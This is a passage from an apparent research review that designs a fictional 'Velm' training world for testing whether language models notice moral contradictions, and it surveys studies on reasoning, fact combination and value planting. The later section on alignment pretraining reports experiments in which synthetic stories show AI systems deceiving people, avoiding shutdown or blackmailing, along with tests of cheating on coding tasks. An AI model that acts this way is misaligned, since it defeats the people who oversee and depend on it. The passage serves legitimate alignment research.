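In the experiments described so far, right and wrong solutions were equally common. When Krestnikov changed the proportions, the models' preference for coherent errors rose with the errors' frequency. Models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions in training were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because a coherent error takes only one form.

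Random errors need a different comparison. With *K* wrong solutions for each correct one, a frequency-matching model gives the correct solution 1/(*K* + 1).

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Frequency matching | Measured share (86 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

Correct solutions thus kept their advantage even when random errors outnumbered them four to one. Part of the growing gap comes from differences in solution length. Where all solutions are equally long, the advantage is 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points.

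Krestnikov also altered 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. One version replaced names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they again showed no sign of preferring the truth. This is a lenient test of an error, though, because a consistent swap preserves most relations between the facts. For example, a sentence naming Paris as the capital of France becomes one naming Tokyo as the capital of Japan, which is also true.

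The other version replaced each name with a random one of the same kind. The original then won about 70% of pairs, but that figure is useless because a typical paragraph contains eight names, each with many possible replacements, so a frequency-matching model would win nearly every pair. Even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 possible replacements, and a model trained on unaltered text gave the right name only 5.6% of the total. The share measure doesn't work when there are too many wrong answers to list, as will be true of most questions about the Velm. Testers can use it for questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a merchant may sell a Velm.

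### When models outperform their sources

A model can do much better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online chess games. Each model was trained only on games between players rated up to a set limit, then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

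They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts it. Close to 0, it always plays the move it considers most likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat its best source. If *k* players choose moves with the probabilities *f*₁ to *fₖ*, such an imitator plays their average, and its expected result *R* is

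*R*(average) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*fᵢ*) ≤ max *R*(*fᵢ*).

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it. At a low temperature, the model instead takes a majority vote. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six poor moves at random. Each poor move gets 10% of the votes, so the best move always wins. If the players all make the same mistake whenever they miss the best move, that mistake gets 60% of the votes and the model plays it every time.

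The third chess model fits this explanation. It was trained on players rated up to 1500 and did not surpass them. In common positions, these players' moves varied less than those of weaker players, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stronger players' errors were too alike to cancel out. They could measure variety only in those positions, mostly openings and endgames, so this reading is plausible but not established. They also point out that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

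In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on invented facts. They built a network of fictional people, places and occupations and simulated experts who each knew part of it. Where an expert lacked a fact, they substituted a random wrong one of the same kind. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For each fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was the most common. If those 80 shared a misconception, the wrong answer would outnumber the right one four to one.

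Shared misconceptions are common, and Abreu and colleagues describe a second way past them. Experts may write mostly about what they know, so that the model learns each subject mainly from people who understand it. In their experiment, experts who knew only 1% of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect model, provided that there were enough of them and they kept to their subjects. For two experts *a* and *b*, the model can beat both only if

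E[(*rₐ*(*x*) − *r_b*(*x*)) (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0.

Here *r*(*x*) is how well an expert answers the question *x*, *g* is that expert's share of the writing on *x*, and E is the average over all questions. In words, experts who answer a question better should also write more about it.

The Velm trade violates this condition. By the society's own law, the jurists are right about whom one may sell, and the merchants, who have the most experience of the trade, are wrong about the Velm. But the merchants wrote 10,000 documents about selling Velm and the jurists wrote none, so the first bracket is positive and the second is negative. Majority voting does no better, because all the merchants agree. A lower temperature would raise the approval rate from 98% to 100%.

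In a third route, the model combines facts that no single expert has all of. When Abreu and colleagues tested this, a model with 1 billion parameters got 34% of the questions right when it answered directly and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

### Both answers remain in the model

The experiments suggest that a model that gives one of two conflicting answers usually hasn't discarded the other. *Where Knowledge Collides* used two biographies for each of 1,000 invented people, identical except for the university or the employer, and one biography for each of another 1,000. The study further trained four existing models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on these texts and examined how the answers formed inside the models.

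A model of this kind processes text in a sequence of layers, and researchers can read off what it would predict if it stopped at any of them. One version of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, was trained on the conflicting biographies, and a comparison version was trained without the contradictions. Their predictions grew more confident at the same pace until layer 40, after which confidence kept rising in the comparison version and fell in the other. The remaining three models also showed the conflict only in their last few layers.

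The researchers then strengthened the small components that contributed most to the answer the model had not given. This switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, so the other fact was still stored in the model. With real disputed or outdated facts, it worked in only 48% to 78% of cases. The researchers also looked for components that handle contradictions in general, but those that mattered in at least half of the cases had only a modest effect. Each fact seems to have its own pathway, and the wording of the question determines which pathway is stronger. The search was coarse and left out whole classes of components, so a general mechanism may still exist. But the results are some evidence against the hope that models already contain a mechanism for detecting contradictions.

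The uncertainty in the last layers does not count as detection here, because the model's output does not mention that its sources conflict. With the Velm books, even this uncertainty might not appear, since no two documents contain opposite answers to the same question.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that a model chooses between the answers it has stored by grouping authors. If some authors are reliable on many subjects and share recognisable features, the model can learn to group them and apply that grouping to subjects on which it has not seen them write.

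The researchers tested this with small models trained on equations from invented authors. Every equation started with its author's name and used a made-up operator with two meanings, such as addition and subtraction. They picked one meaning at random and called it true. Three authors used all four operators, and four others used only three. In one version of the text, two of the first three authors nearly always used the true meanings, and the third nearly always used the false ones. The model then predicted that an author who had been truthful with three operators would also be truthful with the fourth, and that an untruthful author would not. In the other version, each of the first three authors was truthful about a different pair of operators. The model's predictions followed no clear pattern, and for the most truthful of the four remaining authors it predicted the false answer.

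The models computed both the true and the false answer, whoever the author was. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal state just before it answered recovered the true result in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%. They recovered the result of an unrelated operation, used as a control, in no more than 48% of cases.

The researchers assigned "true" at random, so addition was no truer than subtraction. The models learned which authors belong together, and they could have learned to group consistent liars just as well. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is favorable. Real texts rarely open with a label for the author, and reliable authors do not agree on everything. In the experiment, both meanings were also about equally easy to compute.

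*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model to show a related way that language models could learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear next to other true ones and false next to false, a model can predict text better by keeping track of which kind it is reading.

Neither approach helps much with the Velm books, because the merchants' entries are as accurate as the physicians' notes. A model that learned to recognise reliable authors would treat both groups as reliable.

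In the tests more relevant to the design, Joshi and colleagues trained an existing chatbot, Alpaca, on true answers to questions that many people get wrong. Its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74% when scored by an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% when scored by people. Training on false answers instead lowered the automatic score to 10%. Training on a fifth of the examples worked as well as training on the full set. Such training seems to change which group of authors a model imitates rather than what it knows.

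The elicitation check could work in the same way. After a few solved examples, a model might switch to answering like a jurist and condemn sales in general, without having connected the law to the Velm's pain. Testers would notice the switch because the model would also condemn the sale of beings that feel nothing.

### From false arithmetic to a moral exception

The Velm trade has the properties of the errors that survive, because it follows a pattern, a single word predicts it, and every merchant takes part. There is fairly strong evidence that a model's default answers will reproduce such a practice, since several independent groups have found support for this in mathematics, altered encyclopedia text, chess and simulated experts. The evidence that coherence itself protects the practice is weaker and comes mostly from Krestnikov.

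Designers could test that claim with another control world. Instead of selling the Velm in all 10,000 of its trade documents, merchants would sell each of the 40 kinds that feel pain in 250 documents and hire it in the other 9,750. The number of unlawful sales would stay the same, but no rule would predict which documents contain them. A model that matched frequencies would give a sale a 2.5% probability for every kind. If models underweight random violations as they did random errors in mathematics, a model trained on this control world should give sales a lower probability than that, while one trained on the main world should still predict that merchants sell the Velm.

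The comparison is weaker beyond default answers. An arithmetic problem has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the training text, and Krestnikov could check it with software. In the Velm world, testers can mark answers right or wrong on whether the law covers the Velm, but not on how a judge should rule, because more than one remedy removes the contradiction. A "share of the correct answer" for the ruling would only measure agreement with the tester.

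The mathematical texts also state both answers openly. No author in the Velm books writes that the sale is unlawful, which makes the moral case harder. But no author denies it either, so a model can infer that the law protects the Velm without contradicting any sentence in its books, whereas a model in Krestnikov's experiment has to favour the truth over thousands of explicit false solutions.

Another difference is that a rule like *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c* replaces the correct rule throughout the wrong solutions, whereas the Velm trade is one exception to a law that merchants obey for 39 kinds out of 40. Among the mathematical errors, it most resembles the unexplained first rung of the ladder, where one step is wrong and everything around it is right. The truth did have an advantage there, but the advantage was smaller in the largest model than in the smallest, so it gives little reason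 to expect that a larger model would help.

A second result suggests the same conclusion. When Krestnikov added steps that check a coherent false result against another area of mathematics, pair accuracy rose from about 50% to between 60% and 71%. Optimists count on this sort of link between subjects, and a false rule that survives in isolation might fail such checks. However, he measured only pair accuracy, which had misled him before. Repeating the experiment with the share measure would take few resources and would be more informative about the Velm than another test with isolated problems.

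Nearly all of these scores measure which answer a model favours, and none measures whether it could recognise that the two answers cannot both be right. A model that splits its probability evenly between 2*x* + 15 and 2*x* + 5 might be unable to detect the conflict, or might detect it immediately if asked.

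## Experiments on connecting statements from separate documents

To detect the conflict over the Velm, a model has to combine the law on pain, the physicians' findings and the merchants' practice, which never appear in the same document. Testers don't show the model any of these documents, so it has to recall all three from its weights.

A model can connect statements from separate documents in a written chain of thought or silently, within the computation that produces its next word. Researchers call the silent kind latent reasoning.

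### Inferring a fact that no document states

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave early evidence that models can form a conclusion from scattered documents. The researchers further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements giving the distance or direction between known cities and a place called "City 50337". The place was Paris, but no document revealed this. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from Paris, so that the model could not guess the answer from a nearby city. The experiment covered five hidden cities, including Paris, with 5,045 statements for each.

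The trained models answered questions about City 50337's country, name and typical food clearly better than the baseline, without writing out any reasoning steps. Models also inferred the bias of a coin from single tosses and the definition of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers used to compare them, though both were unreliable. GPT-3.5 did worse when it was given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt than when it was trained on them. The researchers therefore think it unlikely that the models worked out the answers from remembered statements at test time, and more likely that they formed the conclusions during training.

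OpenAI has long since replaced both models, but the result is still evidence that training can leave a model with a conclusion nobody wrote down. It is weaker evidence about the Velm. Training rewards a model for inferring that City 50337 is Paris, because this helps it predict all 5,045 statements about the city, but concluding that the law protects the Velm doesn't help it predict any Velm book. Training on the books does reward a related inference, that merchants hire the beings that feel pain and sell the rest, because it helps predict the trade documents for 59 of the 60 kinds.

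Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, tested deductions from a few separate statements, which is closer to what the Velm require. They added new symbols to two existing models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and trained only the numbers that represent those symbols. For example, they trained on statements that *v*₁ is smaller than *v*₂ and that *v*₂ is smaller than *v*₃, then asked the models whether *v*₁ is smaller than *v*₃, again without a chain of thought.

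When the training text contained only the statements logically needed, Llama and Mistral both averaged 45% across all the relations tested. This result is inconclusive because it is above the 39% expected from guessing yes and no in the same proportions as the training text, but below the 50% expected from a coin toss. With additional examples, including statements that a relation did not hold, Llama scored 65% and Mistral 60%, against a baseline of 49%. The painless kinds in the Velm books serve a similar purpose to these negative statements.

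Both models compared two symbols more accurately the further apart they were in the order, even though a chain of deductions would then need more steps. The models had probably assigned each symbol an approximate size and compared the sizes. The law on pain has no such scale, so a model would have to make the deduction.

### Two facts and no written steps

Most research on silent combination uses questions that take two facts to answer. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, the "bridge entity" that links the two facts, and then recall that his mother was Lula. For the Velm, the bridge is the ability to feel pain, which links the physicians' notes to the law.

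The experiments used three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first test was whether a model identified the singer, measured by whether internal signs of Stevie Wonder's name were stronger for "the singer of 'Superstition'" than for a phrase describing someone else. The second was whether the model used that result, measured by artificially strengthening those signs and checking whether the answer moved closer to the one it gave when the question named Stevie Wonder directly. The first test succeeded in about 70% of cases and the second in about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Both succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

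Larger models were clearly better at identifying the bridge entity, but hardly any better at using it. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might reflect a fundamental limitation of current architectures or pretraining. A structural limit on detecting contradictions would produce a similar pattern, with more parameters improving recall but not the use of what the model recalls. However, the study covered only three model sizes, and results varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of the types, both steps worked in more than 80% of cases.

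When a model answers a question about real facts, it may also have memorised the answer instead of combining separate facts. For example, its training text may already have named the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by using 693 invented trios of two people and a city, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on questions and answers about the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the trios, the training text also answered the combined question, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in, both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243.

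When the models wrote out the steps, they answered these questions well. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance, even though they recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. The two models that allowed the measurement also assigned the correct city no higher probability than answers to other questions.

The result depended on where the facts came from. When both facts always appeared in the same training document, Llama answered some of the combined questions correctly without steps. It also did so when the facts were absent from its training but appeared in its prompt, among facts about ten other trios. In a further experiment, only one of the two facts was invented. For instance, the model was trained on the fact that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and had already learned in pretraining who created Scala. It recalled over 99% of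 the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so perfect combination would have given roughly 64% correct answers. It got about 20% without steps, well above chance but far from reliable.

Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why one real fact made such a difference. The result bears on whether to train a new Velm model or use an existing one. An existing model learned modern morality in pretraining but would learn the invented society's jurists' law only from the planted documents. It may therefore connect the Velm's pain with modern morality more easily than with the jurists' law.

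### Why a model may know both facts and not combine them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through their layers in a fixed order. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in an early layer and her marriage to Russ in a late one, it identifies her as Russ's spouse only after passing the layer that holds her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the marriages and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. Answers given without intermediate steps stayed near chance. Adding a training objective that pushed the model to identify the spouse internally did not help either.

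They suspected a mismatch of form instead. In training, the model learned to produce "Hay" as an answer to one question and to read it as part of another. To answer the combined question silently, it has to use its internal result for "Hay" as if it had read the name, but nothing in training makes the two forms alike.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) supported this idea with a more controlled experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained eight-layer models from scratch on 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 entities. Of these facts, 95% could be used to build the 273,600 combined training examples, and the other 5% appeared only on their own. In the table, which compares ordinary training with a changed design, I call the first group "practised" and the second "isolated".

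| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary training | Looped design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

With ordinary training, the model's ability to connect two facts depended on the second fact. Its lower layers identified the bridge entity by about layer 5, even from an isolated fact. The upper layers then had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation, and they could do so only for facts that had been used this way in training. When a model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers pass it on to the output, so training on an isolated fact doesn't train the upper layers to combine it with another.

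Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this account by giving the upper layers extra training on the isolated facts, presented in the model's internal form rather than as text. Accuracy rose substantially, even though the extra training included no combined examples. They then tried the looped design, where the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The internal result of the first pass goes back into the same weights that process the text, so the internal form and the text form have to become alike. This fixed most of the failures, and a version trained on real facts in ordinary language scored 66% even when both facts were isolated.

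The looped model has half as many distinct layers as the ordinary one, so a lack of parameters cannot have caused the original failure. Adding trainable layers improved the looped model further. In these experiments, the ordinary design imposed a structural limit, and capacity began to matter once looping removed that limit. The researchers didn't test whether a far larger ordinary model would overcome the limit without looping.

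No document in the Velm books applies the law to the Orrin or to any other kind, so on this account a model with an ordinary design would know the law but be unable to apply it silently to the Velm. A further control world could test this. Its jurists would name 20 of the 39 protected kinds and declare that nobody may sell them, but would not mention the other 19 or the Velm. If a model then extended the law to those 19 but not to the Velm, that would show that it could apply the law silently and that the merchants' practice had overridden the law for the Velm. Twenty kinds may be too few, though, since the models in the experiment had hundreds of thousands of combined examples.

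Writing out the steps avoids the mismatch more simply. Once a model has written "Velm feel pain", those words are part of its input, and it can retrieve the law as it would for any other question.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to teach models to write useful reasoning steps. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities or only makes a model use its existing abilities more often.

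To tell the two apart, they often count a problem as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 128 attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will solve it at least once in 128 with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 72%.

Reinforcement learning could raise a model's success on a single attempt from 1% to 90% without giving it a new ability. A large rise in the score for 128 attempts is better evidence that the model has gained one.

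Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used this measure on models with 100 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on word problems needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved the score for one attempt but not for 128 attempts. When they rewarded solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than in the training problems, the score for 128 attempts rose on those problems and on harder ones with up to 20. Rewarding solutions to problems that were much too hard did not raise the score, presumably because the models almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

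They also varied the pretraining data. The models saw problems of every length in one setting, such as a zoo, but only the simplest ones in another, such as a school. When the simple school problems made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning did not teach the models to solve longer school problems. At 1% it did, even for problems with 20 operations. A designer could therefore set the share of Velm documents in which people apply a rule to a case, as in the toll disputes, at zero, 1,000 and 10,000 in a million. The threshold for legal rules may well differ from the one for arithmetic.

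Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They taught an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with 11 scrambled symbols. Some copies learned from worked examples that calculated forwards from the start, some from examples that worked backwards from the result, undoing the operations, and some from both. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then affected these three groups very differently.

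| Worked examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The copies that could use both methods gained most because they learned which method suited each problem. No copy developed the method missing from its examples.

The same study tested combination directly by linking several problems so that each depended on the answer to the one before. When the worked examples included linked pairs, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems, but when they contained only separate problems, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' (2025) finding that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine functions it already knew. The study used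 one small model and one kind of arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the other result is wrong.

He, Li and colleagues found a similar gap in three families of models in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026). They rewarded some copies of the models for single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others for whole sequences of operations. Training on single operations often improved performance on them but did little for sequences, whereas training on sequences improved both. The gap was widest in tasks that required a model to work along separate branches and then merge the results.

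The Velm question also has branches, because the model has to work out what the law implies, recall what merchants do and compare the two. But it is much shorter than most of these tasks, so accumulated errors should matter little. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes three steps correctly in 86% of cases, but thirty steps in only 21%.

Other results favour reinforcement learning. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing mathematics problems joined together, then tested them on chains of three. Compared with reinforcement learning on the separate problems, this raised accuracy from 40% to 69% at 4 billion parameters, from 46% to 74% at 8 billion, from 70% to 80% at 14 billion and from 58% to 78% at 30 billion. The smaller models gained more, whereas the larger ones should have if capacity were the obstacle. This is weak evidence against a capacity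 limit, because the 14-billion model had less room to improve.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic operations to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and found solutions with unfamiliar structures, but they stayed weak on some deep, lopsided structures.

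These findings conflict less than they seem to. Models learned to build longer or different combinations when their training already included some combinations, whether in pretraining, in worked examples or in the rewarded problems. It is still unclear whether rewards can start this learning when a model has seen only the separate parts. The Velm books don't depend on the answer, because the toll disputes and the worked problems give the model examples of combining parts on other subjects.

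The results could still depend on the method of reasoning training. The Velm design teaches written steps through worked examples. He and colleagues found that models trained this way did well on problems of familiar length but much worse on longer ones, while reinforcement learning carried over better. If worked problems about tolls don't help a model with the Velm, the training method may be the reason. The designer could check this by training a fourth copy of each of the 48 pretrained models with reinforcement learning instead.

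Those rewards should cover the reasoning steps as well as the answer. A model that guesses between "lawful" and "unlawful" is right half the time, so rewarding only the answer would also reward bad reasoning. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue also rewarded correct intermediate steps, first-attempt accuracy on the harder problems rose by 4% to 5%.

All five studies put all the necessary information in the prompt. None tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to search its memory for a law and a medical fact from different books in its training data.

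### What a failure to detect would mean

If a Velm model reports no conflict, testers can narrow down the reason by asking it for the separate facts, then asking whether the law protects the Velm, once with written reasoning steps and once without.

| What is missing | Separate facts | Does the law protect the Velm? | May a merchant sell a Velm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Wrong or uncertain | Wrong, with or without steps | Quotes the practice |
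| Silent combination | Correct | Correct only with steps | Quotes the practice unless it writes steps |
| A prompt to look for a conflict | Correct | Correct | Quotes the practice, even with steps |

A model that lacks the capacity to store its training facts can appear unable to draw inferences from them. In *A Controlled Study for Memorization and Emergence of Relational Semantics in LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. Most of the text stated each relationship in both directions, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For 500 families, the text gave only one direction, and the best models correctly answered over 95% of questions about the omitted direction. When the researchers increased the number of families described in both directions to 200,000, accuracy on these questions fell below 5%.

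However, training on more families made the models better at applying the same rule to new people whose relationship appeared in the prompt. The models had evidently learned the rule but probably could no longer recall the 500 families. This work has not gone through peer review, but it shows why testers should check recall before concluding that a model cannot reason. If a Velm model lacks storage capacity, more parameters or more documents about the missing facts should help.

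A model may also recall every fact and still answer wrongly, even after writing out its reasoning steps. Testers can then put the law and a physician's note in the prompt. If the model answers correctly, it can make the inference but could not combine the two facts from memory. If it still fails, it cannot make the inference, though a larger model or one better trained to reason might.

If a model can't combine statements from separate documents without writing out steps, that would be little evidence about morality, because the model should fail in the same way on the neutral conflict about the Velm's coat. The experiments with two facts suggest that making the model larger may not be enough to fix this. Balesni and colleagues consider the effect of size unsettled, though, because the gap between answers with and without steps on real facts may be narrowing in larger models. The practical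 remedy for a developer is to let the model write out the steps.

Written steps help only if the model writes the right ones. In the experiments with two facts, the question always indicates which steps are needed. For example, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" refers to both the spouse and the birthplace. "May a merchant sell a Velm?" mentions neither pain nor the law on pain, and the merchants' books already contain an answer. A model could write several sensible steps about prices and stamped bills of sale without ever using what the physicians wrote.

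An open question, such as whether anyone in this society breaks its laws, is harder still. The physicians write that Velm feel pain, so a model learns to get from the Velm to pain. Starting from the law, it has to get from pain to the beings that feel it. Language models often fail at such reversals, and a model trained on "A is B" may not learn that B is A.

None of the experiments on combining facts tests whether a model will look for a conflict unprompted. Testers of the Velm model could test this by giving more help with each question, first asking about the sale alone, then mentioning a law on pain, and finally asking whether that law covers the Velm. If the model objects only at the last question, it has shown that it can confirm a contradiction somebody else found, but not that it can find one itself.

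## Experiments that plant values or train moral reasoning

The experiments so far used birthplaces and equations, which carry no moral weight, so they leave open whether models learn values from text in the same way. Several groups have planted values in training text, usually to make AI systems behave well, and others have rewarded models for their answers to moral cases. Nearly all of them taught one value or one moral theory at a time, so their results show much more about how values spread to new cases than about whether a model notices when two values conflict.

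### Stories about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on text about treacherous machines makes it more treacherous. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, better documents, a stage developers call midtraining.

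The researchers added synthetic documents to the training text of two models, making up about 1% of the text. These included news articles, research papers and film plots, each about an AI system facing a high-stakes choice. In one model's documents, the system always acted as its developers intended (aligned behaviour), while in the other's it took the misaligned option, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. A third model was trained on only the ordinary text, and the researchers removed most documents about AI from the fourth model's text.

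Each of the test's 4,174 short scenarios offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents described situations similar to 2,671 of these scenarios. The researchers based the other 1,503 on a textbook and wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios similar to the documents | Held-out scenarios |
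|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents helped almost as much on the held-out scenarios as on the familiar ones, which is good evidence that the model learned a general tendency rather than a list of answers. The effect of the misaligned documents did not generalize this way. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of scenarios in the same format, so the held-out ones were new but not very different.

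The effect also persisted after further training on conversations and on preferences between answers. When both models were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the aligned documents chose badly in 9% of the familiar scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text.

The model may have resolved a contradiction, since the web text still contained plenty of villainous machines, but frequency matching could explain the result just as well. The synthetic documents may have made up most of what the model had read about AI systems in this kind of situation, but nobody counted. Many of them also described the system considering the misaligned action and rejecting it, a step the Velm books leave out.

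Like the full design, this experiment used models trained from scratch, planted text that differed between otherwise matched models, and held-out cases. But it used only one model size and one run per condition, and it included no reasoning training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) added the reasoning training. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of misaligned ones and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, coding and similar problems, without safety training.

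On the multiple-choice scenarios from the original study, the copies still ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on aligned documents best and the one trained on misaligned documents worst. The gaps were smaller than before, and even smaller on the held-out scenarios. All three copies also chose the aligned action far more often than the original models had.

The difference mostly disappeared on seven conversational tests, which covered obedience to OpenAI's rules, deception in real ChatGPT conversations and willingness to blackmail someone, among other things. The two copies trained on extra documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three copies did not differ significantly on average in tasks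 where the model acts on its own, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating.

The planted values persisted through reasoning training only on questions that closely resembled the documents. Reasoning training cannot fully explain why they didn't persist on other questions, because the same trained copies still differed on the multiple-choice scenarios. How closely the test resembles the documents seems to matter more. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may be too few, although Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from 500 million tokens added at the end of training. After later conversational training, the model with these late additions chose the misaligned action in 15.2% of scenarios, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on the documents throughout.

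More surprisingly, the model behaved at least as well in conversation after training on either kind of document, even those about misaligned AI, as it did without them. Perhaps reading about a moral problem draws a model's attention to it, however the story ends. If so, the 100 condemnations of the trade in the Velm experiment could change a model's answers merely by discussing it. The designer therefore needs another control world, with 100 documents that discuss the trade at the same length without judging it.

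### Moral comments inside ordinary text

The full paper on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also reports on a larger model than the 1.7-billion-parameter ones described earlier, with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of values in numbered articles. A language model then read the openings of 51.4 million web documents, about a tenth of the total, and wrote a short first-person comment on each, guided by the constitution. Harmful and harmless documents contributed equal amounts of commentary. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training text.

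One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another only during midtraining, and a third not at all. All three were then trained on 300,000 conversations written in the same voice as the comments.

The researchers tested the models on dilemmas that training had not targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and has to choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. Models trained with comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values and chose the risky option less often than the other models, which ranked learning and creativity highest.

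| Reduction in risky choices when comments ran from the start | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with comments only in midtraining | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Compared with no comments | about 2 points | 18 points |

This apparent gain in moral ability could come from the larger model's size or from its additional training text. It was trained on five times as much text as the smaller model, or 167 tokens per parameter instead of 59. Training the small model on 500 billion tokens and the large one on 100 billion would separate the two effects.

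In another test, the researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article from the later training, then gave the model prompts to which that article applied. They did this separately for each of five articles. The model with comments from the start still cited the missing articles, at 21% of its usual rate on average, though it never cited one of the five, which the comments had rarely mentioned. The model without comments never cited a missing article, as expected, because nothing in its training had mentioned it. A model can therefore keep a value from pretraining even when later training never repeats it, though citing an article is easier than acting on it.

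When the researchers rewrote the comments in the third person at the smaller scale, the model followed the constitution little better than one without comments. Nothing in the Velm books is written in the model's own voice, so the model may learn the law as something that jurists believe and not apply it when it answers for itself. Testers should therefore ask the model for a ruling on the Velm twice, once as a judge in the invented society and once without any role.

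The dilemmas in this study do set one value against another, so they test something close to resolution. But each question states both sides, so the model doesn't have to discover the conflict. The comments also contain explicit moral judgements, which no author in the main Velm world makes.

### Compassion for beings the text never mentions

*Alignment midtraining for animals* is closest in subject to the Velm. Its researchers further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 2,700 synthetic memos, abstracts and news articles (the number varies between experiments). These documents claimed that projects turn out better when they consider animal welfare. None told the reader to care about animals, so the model had to learn the value from what the institutions in the documents took for granted.

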